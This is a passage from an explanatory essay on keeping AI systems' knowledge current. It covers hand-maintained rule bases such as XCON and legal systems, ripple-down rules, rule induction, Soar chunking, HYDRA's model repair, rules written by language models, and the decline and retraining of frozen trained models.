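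In the toy factory, placing a board would be one problem space. The program would propose cabinets 1, 2 and 3, then eliminate any that didn't suit the board. The new fact about connectors would become an elimination rule: "IF the board is type B and was made since May, THEN rule out cabinet 2." The engineer would no longer have to work out whether the new rule goes before or after the placement rule, because elimination always precedes application. RIME makes the order of work explicit, but cabinet 3 would still lack a fan unless someone knew that B boards need cooling.

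Soloway and colleagues assessed the "potential" of the RIME version to be easier to maintain while Digital was still writing it. An assessment at that stage can compare how the two programs are organised and how much a maintainer would have to understand before making a given change. It can't show that upkeep became easier over several years of new products, because those years had not happened yet. A fair long-term test would need, among other things, time and staff turnover, since a programmer who has just written tidy code also understands it best. Bachant (1988), in *RIME*, describes the language modestly, as a step towards a tool that would acquire configuration knowledge, and says that even XCON's own task did not seem well enough understood to design such a tool.

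### What the savings have to cover

Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that XCON saved Digital $25 million a year. Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* repeats that figure and adds that the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy. If accuracy means the share of orders with no mistakes, between 1,600 and 4,000 orders contained mistakes.

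The evidence on cost is much vaguer. Polit says that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system, and Wright and colleagues call XCON's maintenance expensive, but neither gives a sum. Dividing $25 million by 3,100 changed rules gives, roughly, about $8,000 per rule. If the $25 million is the saving before maintenance, XCON's savings covered its upkeep as long as the average change cost less than that, including the expert's time, the testing and a share of the training. In the 1980s, a change that took one engineer a week would probably have cost less than $8,000, but one that took several specialists a month would have cost more.

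Digital could spread the cost of maintenance over tens of thousands of orders. A smaller firm with the same number of product changes but a hundredth of the orders would have paid nearly as much for maintenance and saved about a hundredth as much. A system can therefore be profitable even when half its rules change every year, but only if it is heavily used.

### Facts in a table

DENDRAL's builders made facts about chemical elements much easier to update by moving them out of the program's code and into a table, as the previous section described. A chemist can add a row without reading the program. A new row is also unlikely to cause errors elsewhere, because the program uses it only for molecules that contain that element. In XCON, nothing similarly limited where a new rule could cause errors.

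XCON also shows that storing facts in a table can still leave many rules to revise. Many of its facts were already outside the rules, in a database of about 20,000 parts, yet half the rules still changed every year.

### When Parliament changes the rules

Legislators can amend the law behind a legal rule base at any time, and a court can change what it means. Having an official text to copy from should make each revision easier, but there can be many revisions. *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992) counts the changes that affected compensation claims by employees of British Coal. In a typical year there were up to 25 relevant court judgments, 20 statutory instruments, 10 technical instructions and 15 policy decisions. British Coal expected about 30 further changes from sources such as new medical opinion. The total could reach 100 a year, or about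 two a week, for a single type of claim.

An old British pension shows how a rule can be correct and still be badly written. Section 39(1) of the Social Security Act gave the pension to people who were over pensionable age on 5 July 1948. Section 27(1) set pensionable age at 65 for men and 60 for women. An experienced clerk might combine the two into a single test and allow claims from men over 108 and women over 103. That test picks out the right people, but someone has to raise both ages every 5 July, even though the law hasn't changed.

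A test based on dates of birth, with men born before 5 July 1883 and women born before 5 July 1888, avoids the yearly correction. It still merges the two sections. If Parliament amended section 27(1), nothing in the rule would show the engineer that it depended on that section. Bench-Capon and Coenen therefore recommend writing the rules so that they follow the structure of the source text, with each rule traceable to its provision:

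- Rule from 27(1): a man's pensionable age is 65 and a woman's is 60.
- Rule from 39(1): a person who was over pensionable age on 5 July 1948, and meets the other conditions, is entitled to the pension.

An engineer can now find the rule that an amendment affects, and the second rule will pick up any change to the first. Statutes can be vague, though, so a useful program may also need an expert's interpretation of them, which has no section number. Bench-Capon and Coenen reply that in the offices they have in mind, this expertise is also written down, as guidance for the clerks, so the rules can follow that text in the same way. Their argument is convincing for a large bureaucracy, but less so for a law firm where a partner knows the best interpretations and hasn't written them down.

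Rules that closely match the text can still conflict with each other. Suppose one rule says that a miner with dermatitis qualifies for compensation, and a newer one says that a miner with dermatitis does not. The two are logically consistent as long as no miner has dermatitis, so a program that checks only for contradictions would miss the conflict until such a miner made a claim. Bench-Capon and Coenen call this a "soft inconsistency" and want maintainers to check for it whenever they add a rule, along with plain contradictions, redundant rules and missing links in the reasoning. Some of the tools they describe for these checks existed only as rough specifications.

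### Exceptions added at the point of failure

Ripple-down rules, a method that Paul Compton and colleagues developed in Australia, make manual revision easier by changing what the expert has to do. Richards (2009) explains in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* that the method was a response to the difficulty of maintaining medium and large rule bases. Earlier methods made little provision for maintenance because their users expected a thorough initial analysis to produce a complete model. Users of ripple-down rules expect the rule base to be incomplete, and they correct it whenever it gets a case wrong.

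The simplest version arranges the rules as a tree of exceptions and stores each rule with the case that prompted it. Suppose the factory starts with one rule, "type B boards go in cabinet 2", stored with board 2, a green board made in March. The program then wrongly assigns board 7, a green type B board made in June, to cabinet 2.

The expert enters the right answer, cabinet 3, and has to give a reason. If she picks "the board is green", the program rejects it, because board 2 is also green and the new rule would send it to the wrong cabinet. The program shows her how the two boards differ, and she picks "made since May". The program adds this as an exception to the first rule and stores board 7 with it. She does not need to read the rest of the rule base or decide where the new rule goes, because the rule that gave the wrong answer determines its place.

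In July the manufacturer uses up some leftover parts. Board 12 is new, but it has the old connector and fits in cabinet 2. The expert adds an exception to the exception, and the tree now has three nodes.

| Board | Node 1: type B? Cabinet 2 | Node 2: made since May? Cabinet 3 | Node 3: old connector? Cabinet 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board 2, made in March | Yes | No | Not tested | Cabinet 2 |
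| Board 7, made in June | Yes | Yes | No | Cabinet 3 |
| Board 12, made in July from leftover parts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cabinet 2 |

The last condition that holds decides the answer. When the expert added node 3, it could have affected only one stored board, board 7, because board 2 never gets past node 2. A new exception can change the answer only for cases that reach it, so the check can stay short even when the tree is large. This is an advantage over XCON, where a new rule could interfere with any rule that used the same facts.

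The method removes the knowledge engineer from routine changes, but it still relies on the expert's judgment. If board 7 had been blue, she could have picked "blue" and the program would have accepted it, because board 2 is green. Every older blue B board would then have gone to cabinet 3 until somebody complained. The expert may also have to enter the same knowledge several times. If the manufacturer also moved the connector on type D boards, she would have to add another exception elsewhere in the tree.

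This simple version gives one answer per case, so it suits sorting and diagnosis better than XCON's long chains of dependent steps. For example, it would place the boards but produce no answer for the fan. Researchers have extended the method to cases with several answers and tried it on web pages, in a high-volume call centre and in simulated football.

The stored cases guard against damage only while their own answers remain correct. If the factory stopped using cabinet 2, boards 2 and 12 would both have the wrong answer on file, and the check would flag the changes the factory needed. Bench-Capon and Coenen similarly argue that in law, adding rules one at a time may work where new knowledge leaves the old knowledge valid, but an amendment can make existing rules useless at once. Somebody then has to decide the stored cases again.

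## Symbolic systems that revise their own rules

With ripple-down rules, the expert only has to pick the condition that separates board 7 from board 2. A program can search for that condition itself if it has a record of which boards fitted, and the rules it finds are as readable as rules an engineer wrote. People had to update XCON by hand because it had no procedure for learning from its mistakes, but other symbolic systems have one.

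### Finding a rule from examples

Deduction starts from rules and derives facts. Inductive logic programming works in the opposite direction: according to *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025), it starts from facts and looks for the rules that best explain them. The user supplies background knowledge B, a set E⁺ of positive examples, which should follow from the rules, and a set E⁻ of negative examples, which should not. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) defines the most common version of the task as finding a hypothesis H, made up of one or more rules, such that:

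- for every e in E⁺, H ∪ B ⊨ e (H is complete)
- for every e in E⁻, H ∪ B ⊭ e (H is consistent)

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". The rules and the background knowledge together must imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

Suppose the rule base contains the rule "all boards fit in cabinet 2". A technician tries two short boards, which fit, and a long one, which doesn't. B contains the length of each board, E⁺ contains "board 1 fits" and "board 2 fits", and E⁻ contains "board 3 fits".

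| Candidate rule | Implies that board 1 (short) fits | Implies that board 2 (short) fits | Implies that board 3 (long) fits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All boards fit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inconsistent |
| Long boards fit | No | No | Yes | Incomplete and inconsistent |
| Short boards fit | Yes | Yes | No | Accepted |

The program changes "all boards fit" to "short boards fit" by adding a condition that excludes board 3 and keeps the other two. This search replaces the old rule, which belief revision could only have dropped.

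Now suppose that both short boards are also red and the long one is green. "Red boards fit" and "boards that are both short and red fit" then meet the definition just as well as "short boards fit". The three rules don't all give the same answer for a short green board, which the technician hasn't tried. *Learning Description Logic Ontologies. Five Approaches. Where Do They Stand?* (2021) points out that infinitely many hypotheses can sometimes fit the same examples.

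A preference for short rules doesn't help the program choose between "short boards fit" and "red boards fit", because the two are equally simple. The technician could test them by trying a short green board, or an engineer could tell the program to ignore colour. The second option relies on the engineer already knowing that colour doesn't affect whether a board fits the cabinet.

People also decide what the program can express. If nobody records where a board's connector is, no rule can refer to its position. Some programs invent new terms, but they build them from terms they already have, so they could not recover the missing position this way. In an example from *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning*, a program that has to define even numbers starts with terms for zero and for the next number after any given one. It invents a relation for "two numbers later" and uses it in the definition.

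### Rules that the program could already have worked out

A program can avoid the colour problem if it contains an explanation of why boards fit. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell et al., 1986) describes a general method for learning from a single example by explaining why that example belongs to the concept being learned.

Suppose the program has a rule that a board fits if it is no longer than the cabinet, and is told that cabinet 2 is 40 cm long and that board 1 is red and 30 cm long. It proves that board 1 fits and then checks which facts the proof used. The proof depends on the lengths but not the colour, so the program can store the rule "any board of up to 40 cm fits in cabinet 2" after a single example.

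Soar, the reasoning architecture that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom first built in 1982, does something similar through chunking. When its rules do not determine what to do next, Soar reaches an impasse and sets up a smaller problem, called a substate, which it reasons about with other rules. When that reasoning produces a result, Soar stores a new rule that gives the same result directly.

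For example, suppose a 35 cm board arrives and no rule assigns it to a cabinet. In the substate, the program compares the board with cabinet 1, which is 30 cm long, and cabinet 2, and chooses cabinet 2. The new rule might be "IF a board is waiting, and it is longer than cabinet 1 but no longer than cabinet 2, THEN put it in cabinet 2". *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains that when the next 35 cm board arrives, the rule matches immediately, so the program skips the impasse and the reasoning that would have followed. Soar can use a rule after learning it once, while ACT-R, another architecture for modelling human thought, has to learn a rule several times before using it.

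Soar therefore changes its own rules while it runs, but the changes may not add any knowledge. In *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, Dietterich (1986) observes that some learning programs appear completely static if one looks only at their knowledge. He distinguishes learning that makes a program more efficient from learning that gives it new knowledge, and puts both chunking and explanation-based generalisation in the first group.

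The notation for consequences makes the difference exact. If R is the rule base and the new rule c already follows from it, then

Cn(R ∪ {c}) = Cn(R).

Adding a rule that follows from the program's existing statements lets it reach the same conclusions faster. "Short boards fit" did not follow from the three board lengths, so adding it lets the program draw new conclusions. That rule could be false even if everything the program started with was true, whereas a rule that follows from true statements must be true.

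Cn doesn't account for time, though, and real programs have deadlines. If a factory program has one second to place a board, a new rule that replaces an hour of reasoning lets it do something it couldn't do in practice before. But chunking alone can't correct a mistaken premise. If the manufacturer moves a connector and the program's rules still depend only on length, chunking will make the program reach the wrong placement faster.

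Chunking can still store new knowledge that reaches the program in other ways. In *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025), a person teaches new words to an agent built in Soar, and chunking turns what the instructor teaches about carrying out new verbs into rules that the agent can reuse. By 1990, Soar researchers had also combined chunking with induction from several examples, which does add knowledge in Dietterich's sense.

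### Planners that repair their own model

A planner simulates actions before it takes them, searching for a sequence that reaches the goal. The simulation uses a model of the planner's world, written as explicit statements about what each action does and what happens without any action. When the world changes, the difference between the simulated and actual results is evidence about what is wrong with the model.

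HYDRA, a system developed mainly at Palo Alto Research Center, uses that evidence to change the model. Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models*, describe the method on CartPole, a standard test in which a program pushes a cart to keep a pole upright for 200 steps. The planner's model contains numbers for the mass of the cart, the length of the pole, gravity and so on. After each attempt, or episode, the program computes an inconsistency score:

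C = Σᵢ γⁱ × ‖observed stateᵢ − expected stateᵢ‖

The factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later differences count for less, which limits the effect of sensor noise. Suppose γ is 0.9 and only the pole's angle matters. If the pole leans 1 degree more than expected at step 1 and 2 degrees more at step 2, the score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.52.

When the score exceeds a preset threshold, the program searches for a repair to its model. It raises or lowers one of the model's numbers by a fixed amount, simulates the same actions again and recomputes the score. It builds on the most promising changes until the score falls below the threshold, then plans the next episode with the repaired model.

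Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, tested HYDRA on a harder, three-dimensional version of CartPole. After seven episodes, they made the cart ten times heavier without giving HYDRA this information. HYDRA's model set the cart's mass at 1, and HYDRA could change that value in steps of 1. In the repair shown in the paper, HYDRA added 9, the correct amount, and the score fell to 0.0068, below the threshold of 0.009.

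Researchers compared HYDRA with the same planner without repair and with two deep Q-networks, which are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to estimate how much reward each action will bring. After the change, one network kept its weights fixed and the other continued training.

| System | Share of full reward just after the change | Later performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without repair | About 40% | Stayed poor |
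| HYDRA | About 40% | About 100% after as few as 6 episodes |
| Deep Q-network, weights fixed | About 20% | Stayed poor |
| Deep Q-network, still training | About 20% | About 40% after 300 episodes |

The comparison shows the value of knowing the right equations, but it is weaker evidence about whether symbolic systems or neural networks adapt better. HYDRA's designers had written the physics into the model and included the cart's mass among 14 numbers that the program could change. The networks had to learn the effects of a heavier cart from their rewards. A fairer comparison would use a network trained on carts of many masses, or one that could also adjust the mass in a simulator.

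Mohan and colleagues also changed the push force and gravity, with more varied results. When they doubled the force of each push from 10 to 20 newtons, HYDRA estimated it at 20 or 21. When they quadrupled it, HYDRA sometimes made a wrong repair first and corrected it after more episodes. Doubling gravity to 20 m/s² caused no significant drop in performance, so HYDRA did not change its model. At 80 m/s², HYDRA kept trying to repair its model, although even a perfect model could not have kept the pole up.

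A repair can restore performance without describing the change correctly. Piotrowski and colleagues tested two altered versions of ordinary CartPole, one with a different pole length and gravity, and the other with a different pole length and cart mass. The planner returned to its best performance in around 20 episodes. But of the two example repairs they print, one changes only the pole's length and the other only gravity, so each misses at least one real change. As with the red boards, several models fitted the observations well enough, and a wrong one may fail when the cart moves in a way the program hasn't yet seen.

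HYDRA also has to detect a change before it can respond. In a version of the video game Angry Birds, it misidentified a new orange bird as a familiar red one, though it could still play. A monitor that compared expected and actual rewards was good at detecting that gravity no longer affected the birds, but barely better than chance at detecting a storm that pushed them off course. The repair method can't yet add a new process such as wind, because it changes only numbers that people have listed in advance. In *Coltrane*, Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) aim for systems that handle many more types of change.

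### Rules written by language models

A large language model can write a rule about wind even if the system's designers did not provide for one. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a model of a video game as hundreds of small Python programs. One program might make the player die on touching a skull, and another might move the player left at a certain speed when left is pressed on a platform.

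The system combines the programs' predictions by multiplying them. If pᵢ is the probability that program i gives to the next state of the game and θᵢ is that program's weight, then

p(next state) ∝ Π pᵢ(next state)^θᵢ.

Suppose program A gives a ball an 80% chance of going up and 20% of going down, and program B gives 40% and 60%. With both weights at 1, the products are 0.32 for up and 0.12 for down, so the combined chance of going up is 0.32 ÷ 0.44, or about 73%. If B usually predicts badly, fitting the weights to recorded play might reduce its weight to 0. Any probability to the power 0 is 1, so B no longer affects the result, and the combined chance becomes A's 80%. The system deletes programs with very low weights. As it plays, it collects more observations, prompts the language model for new programs and fits the weights again.

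Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave the system a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames for each of two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. It then trained for at most 3,000 steps. They also tested it, without a demonstration, on altered versions with rearranged or additional objects. They compared it with baselines including WorldCoder, which writes its model as one program, and PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method. Pong scores are the player's points minus the opponent's in a game to 21.

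| Method | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned much more from a little data, but it lost at Pong by a wide margin, while PPO won comfortably after 20 million steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, it was the only method that collected the key. In a separate count, its planning succeeded in five of nine tries on that game and four of nine on an altered version. Anyone can read a single rule in its model of the game, but the model has more than 4,000 lines of code, so checking all of it would take a lot of work. The system also needs another program to turn each frame into a list of objects,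 and the researchers had to adapt that program by hand for each game.

Several systems from 2026 apply the same idea to rule bases for practical tasks. In *RuleChef* (2026), a language model writes executable rules from examples and people's corrections. The finished rules run without the model, so the running system is predictable and needs little compute. *Memento 3* (2026) keeps the language model involved. The model writes a rulebook in words and a program that carries it out. When a prediction fails, the model has to determine whether the rule was wrong or the program didn't follow it. The written rules change, while the model's weights stay frozen.

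A correction has to be applied to the right task or rule. If a user tells an assistant to "be detailed this time", *TellOnce* (2026) applies the request only to the current task and leaves the stored preference unchanged. It uses a lasting correction to update an existing rule where possible, and stores each rule with its conditions, its exceptions and the feedback behind it. *Learning on the Job* (2026) combines two verified rules for similar situations into one, with different conditions for each action. For example, rules with the actions "cabinet 2" and "cabinet 3" could become one rule for B boards with a branch for each date of manufacture. The model is instructed to copy each action word for word and never to invent a condition.

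New rules can still make previously correct answers wrong, much as edits to XCON did. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) therefore has the language model revise a program of clinical rules using both the cases the current version gets wrong and those the latest revision made worse. It keeps the earlier versions and uses separate validation data to choose among them at the end, so a bad intermediate revision need not harm the final program.

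The clearest numbers come from *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026). The system answers questions about clinical trials, and some answers depend on values it has to work out from other data. The researchers simulated an expert's corrections by giving the system the right values for 299 questions. From these, it wrote 24 small programs for working out values and stored 72 approved queries for selecting trials. On 1,201 other questions, the share of correct values rose from 84.6% to 92.6%, which cut errors by about half.

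To check whether the system had only remembered values for particular trials, the researchers repeated the experiment with corrections from half of the trials. Accuracy on the other half still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so most of the improvement came from rules that also applied to other trials.

For a group of 17 questions about a class of drugs called anti-VEGF agents, the system reused a rule it had learned for a neighbouring group. Its F1 score, which falls when an answer omits correct items or includes incorrect ones, dropped from 100% to 5.9% on these questions. The average score still improved, but a clinician who asked only about anti-VEGF agents would have seen the system get much worse.

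### Noise, search, labels and approval

Strict inductive logic programming can reject a true rule because of one mistaken example. Suppose 100 short boards fit, but a technician holds the next one the wrong way round and reports that it doesn't fit. The program then has to reject the rule "short boards fit" because it contradicts that report.

One remedy is to tolerate some errors and prefer the rule with the lowest score, where the score is the rule's number of conditions plus the number of examples it gets wrong. "Short boards fit" has one condition and one error, so it scores 2. "Short boards fit unless they were made on 3 May at plant 2" has three conditions and no errors, so it scores 3. The program keeps the simple rule and treats the one contrary report as noise. If ten boards from that plant and date fail, the simple rule scores 11 and the longer one still scores 3, so the program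 adopts the exception. *RIMRULE* (2026), which extracts rules from the failures of language-model agents, uses a more formal version of this idea called minimum description length. Ignoring isolated errors delays the response to real drift, because the first few cases look exactly like noise.

The number of possible rules also grows quickly. If boards have 20 yes-or-no properties, a rule can require each property, require its absence or ignore it, so a single rule has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sets of conditions. HYDRA's search has the same problem. With 14 numbers that can go up or down, there are about 50 million repairs of up to nine steps, but only 252 if each repair may change only one number. Mohan and colleagues' general search avoided most of the 50 million by trying promising changes first, and it repaired the model of the heavy cart in 19 seconds. The search that changed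 one number took 1.34 seconds on average, but it can't fully describe a change in two numbers at once. Language models avoid searching through every possibility by proposing a few plausible rules, though the right rule may not be among them.

Every method here that corrects mistakes needs information about the right outcome. HYDRA gets this easily from its sensors, which show where the cart went after each push. The information is harder to get for rules that make decisions, because no sensor detects, for example, that an office has wrongly refused a pension. When a rule gives the wrong answer in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026), a program sends the language model the correct answer and prompts it for a better rule, which works only if somebody has that answer. *RIMRULE* similarly assumes reliable signals of failure and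 acknowledges that some deployments do not have them.

Because a learned rule can fail as badly as the one for anti-VEGF agents, many operators want a person to approve each change. The clinical-trial system stores each rule with a record of how it was validated, and an expert must approve it. In *Agent Gym* (2026), an expert describes a correction in ordinary language and the system drafts a rule. If the draft still has unwanted side effects after three attempts, the system shows it to the expert with a warning. Before saving an approved rule, the system checks for conflicts and backs up the whole rule base so people can reverse the change. It also records who approved the rule and which cases prompted it. For some uses, *Agent Gym* recommends a second approval from a manager.

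Requiring a person to approve new rules brings back part of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, although reading 24 programs is probably quicker than interviewing an expert and writing the same rules by hand. The 299 corrections in the clinical-trial study came from an answer key, so the study doesn't show how long real experts would need or how often they would be wrong. If every rule needs approval, the running system only drafts changes, and the rules it uses stay fixed, like XCON's, until a person accepts a new one.

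## Trained models that stop learning at release

A training procedure finds a model's weights, so nobody has to write out the model's knowledge by hand. Training usually stops at release. The released program applies the weights but cannot change them, much as XCON could not change its own rules.

### One training step

Suppose a clinic wants to tell patients how long they will wait. Its model has a single weight, w, for the minutes that each person in the queue adds:

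predicted wait = w × people ahead

Training starts from a guess, say w = 3. In the clinic's records, one patient had 4 people ahead and waited 20 minutes. The model predicts 12, which is 8 minutes too short. The training procedure turns this error into a number to reduce, called the loss. A common choice is the squared error, which here is L = (12 − 20)² = 64. Gradient descent then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

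new w = old w − η × dL/dw

The step size is η (eta). The gradient, dL/dw, is the rate at which the loss rises as w rises. For this patient it is 2 × (12 − 20) × 4 = −64, which is negative, so increasing w reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 3 + 0.64 = 3.64, the prediction becomes 14.56 minutes and the squared error falls to about 30. A second step takes w to about 4.08, and further steps bring it close to 5. The toy spam filter's weights changed in a similar way.

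A large neural network has billions of weights in many layers, and a weight in an early layer affects the output only through the later ones. A procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the output to compute a gradient for every weight. Each weight then gets the same kind of update as w.

Every training step uses the patient's actual wait. Predicting a new patient's wait requires only w and the queue length, so the clinic can install the model without the training procedure.

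### After the last step

The clinic releases the model with w = 5 and later opens a second examination room, which halves the waits. A patient with 4 people ahead now waits 10 minutes, but the model predicts 20. One more training step would lower w from 5 to 4.2. The released program doesn't take that step, because it never computes a loss. If θ stands for all the weights, it computes

output = f(θ, input).

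Like the rule base R in the production cycle, θ appears only on the right-hand side, so using the model never changes it, and the thousandth patient gets the same wrong estimate as the first. The model is worse than a rule base in one respect, because a rule engine can stop when no rule matches, whereas this formula produces a number for any queue, including one of 400 people.

Current large language models are largely static because training on new tasks often damages old abilities, according to Goemans, Altman and colleagues in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026). Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says that praising a chatbot during a conversation doesn't change its weights, and considers this good for now because hostile users could otherwise teach the model to be racist. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, argues that static weights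 build trust: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." Freezing keeps the clinic's formula the same from day to day, but that formula becomes wrong once the second room opens.

### Measuring the decline

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested how model quality changes over time after training. They used 32 datasets: temperature and humidity in Basel, examination delays at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 American airports and the prices of 11 stocks. They trained four standard types of model (a linear model, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a simple neural network) on each dataset, giving 128 model-dataset pairs.

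They then simulated 20,000 releases. For each one, the computer picked a random date, trained a model on the preceding year and tested it on data from some number of days later. The measure was a ratio:

relative error = mean squared error on the later data ÷ mean squared error at release

If the clinic's mean squared error were 25 at release and 50 a year later, the ratio would be 2.

Vela and colleagues report that quality declined in 91% of the pairs. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed suddenly. One neural network predicted the weather accurately for about a year before its errors rose sharply, though a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. In some cases the median error stayed low while the worst errors grew, so a manager who checked only the median would have missed the problem.

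The 91% is not an estimate for AI systems in general. Vela and colleagues never state how much the error had to rise to count as a decline, and 26 of the 32 datasets came from airports or the stock market. The study also predates today's large language models. But they tested the models under fairly favorable conditions, keeping only models that started out well and datasets without abrupt changes in the outcome.

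They conclude that ageing is different from drift, partly because one model could fail on data that another handled well. The two are hard to separate that cleanly. A frozen model is a fixed function, so its average error can change only if the cases or their right answers change. The choice of model determines how much a given change increases the error. For example, a random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a share price above the highest one in that data, whereas a linear model can follow a rising price further. This supports their advice to measure a model's errors directly and not rely on checks of the data alone.

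### Easier games, lower scores

A frozen policy can fail even when a change makes its task easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents trained on Atari video games and tested them on versions altered by overwriting values in the game's memory. In Freeway, for instance, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in one altered version all the cars stand still.

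Pong shows why an agent might fail. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Trained agents had come to rely on the opponent's paddle. When the researchers made the opponent stand still after returning the ball, the agents' scores fell, although the ball moved as before. The original game could not have revealed this reliance, because the two heights almost always match in it.

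Each agent had trained on 200 million frames. Across 17 games and about 30 variations, every type of agent did significantly worse on the altered versions. IMPALA, the best of the standard methods, still averaged above the human expert level, but in a closer comparison of 15 games, it lost more than half its performance in ten of them.

The researchers also recruited about 130 people, who practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played an altered version for 15. People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the altered version added police cars that constantly chased the player, and clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the altered version had a different maze.

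People had one advantage in this comparison, because they could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents' weights were fixed. The comparison therefore can't separate how well people had understood the original game from how fast they adjusted. It does show that the agents failed at tasks most people found no harder than the original game, and that an agent can get a high score before release with a poor method.

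Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that first turn the picture into a list of objects with positions and colours. One type, SCoBots, chooses its moves with decision trees, which are close to if-then rules. As expected, colour changes hardly affected these object-based agents. SCoBots' performance fell by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance for all the object-based agents. A readable tree can depend on the opponent's paddle just as a neural network can, although a person is more likely to spot this dependence in the tree.

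### Retraining from detection to release

Retraining begins when someone, or some program, decides that the model may be out of date. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a factory system with a weekly check. It retrains if performance falls below a limit set for that factory, if technicians have replaced or serviced equipment, or if enough new data has accumulated. It also compares recent sensor readings with the training data, using among other tests the Population Stability Index:

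PSI = Σᵢ (nᵢ − oᵢ) × ln(nᵢ ÷ oᵢ)

Here oᵢ and nᵢ are the shares of the old and new data in group i. If 80% of the clinic's patients used to face a short queue and 20% a long one, and the shares are now 60% and 40%, the index is about 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.20. If the shares hadn't changed, it would be 0. Someone has to choose how high the index must be to cause concern.

This index would miss the clinic's second room. The queues might be as long as before, so the inputs would look the same, and only the waits would have changed. To detect that change, the clinic has to record how long people waited.

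Those recorded waits are also the labels for the next round of training, and some organisations can get labels much more easily than others. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes LEAP, which predicts how fast computing jobs will run on different hardware. Every job that LEAP places produces a measured speed, so no one has to label it. In factory inspection, people have to label new images. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) points out that the quality engineers who notice a model's errors are not the engineers who can retrain it. It puts the delay in regulated manufacturing at weeks to months, but this is a general observation rather than a measurement.

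LEAP retrains every night on the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 job attempts, and sets aside the most recent day as a test. If the clinic also retrained nightly on a 30-day window, then a week after the second room opened, its data would include 7 days of the new waits and 23 days of the old ones. With similar queues each day, training would produce a weight of about 4.4, and a patient with 4 people ahead would get an estimate of nearly 18 minutes instead of 10. The weight would reach 2.5 only after 30 days. A shorter window would react faster but might leave out useful history. In one of Vela and colleagues' tests, a neural network trained on three months of weather had higher seasonal peaks in its error than one trained on a full year.

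The next step is to check whether the new version is better. The factory system trains several candidates, tests each on past data and advances only the one with the best score. Another method is a canary release, in which the new version handles a small share of live cases first. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tested a way of choosing those cases that made the estimate of the new version's performance 2.3 times tighter. On ELEC2, a standard set of electricity market data, this did not lead to better decisions. The trial covered 300 cases, and even a precise estimate from those might not hold for the next 10,000. The clinic would have the same problem if it tested a new model on a quiet day.

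LEAP releases each night's model by saving it as a separate version that nobody can alter and then updating a pointer to it. The programs that use the model follow the pointer, so they switch to the new version without any change to their code. The company can also go back to any old version it hasn't deleted.

### What people still decide

Retraining has the same stages as the rule change in the factory, but data does more of the work.

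| Stage | Changing a rule by hand | Retraining a model |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | A user reports a wrong answer | A program compares errors or inputs with a limit that people set |
| Finding the right answer | An expert explains the general rule | Records or labellers supply answers to individual cases |
| Making the change | A knowledge engineer writes conditions and an action | Gradient descent sets the weights, using inputs, a loss and a time window that people chose |
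| Checking it | The team reruns old cases and can read the edited rule | The team tests on recent cases, since the change in the weights is rarely readable |
| Releasing it | The team installs a new version | The team or a scheduled program installs a new version |

Retraining saves the most work in the second and third rows, because nobody at the clinic has to work out that a second room halves the wait, or even connect the room with the shorter waits. But a receptionist who knows the opening date could have a rule ready that morning, whereas retraining has to wait until patients have been seen with the second room open.

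People's choice of loss and inputs also limits what new data can correct. Squared error treats an estimate 8 minutes too long as equally bad as one 8 minutes too short. If patients mind short estimates much more, the clinic needs a different loss, which it can't get by collecting more records. A model that takes only the length of the queue as input can't allow for the number of open rooms, however often the clinic retrains it. If one room closes every Friday, the estimates for Fridays will be too short.

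Vela and colleagues warn that automatic retraining can fail to settle on good weights and that its results can depend on random starting values. They note that healthcare and other high-risk fields have often avoided automatic retraining for such reasons. A simpler danger would be a faulty clock at the clinic, because nightly retraining would fit the weights to the wrong times.

### When a new version is worth its cost

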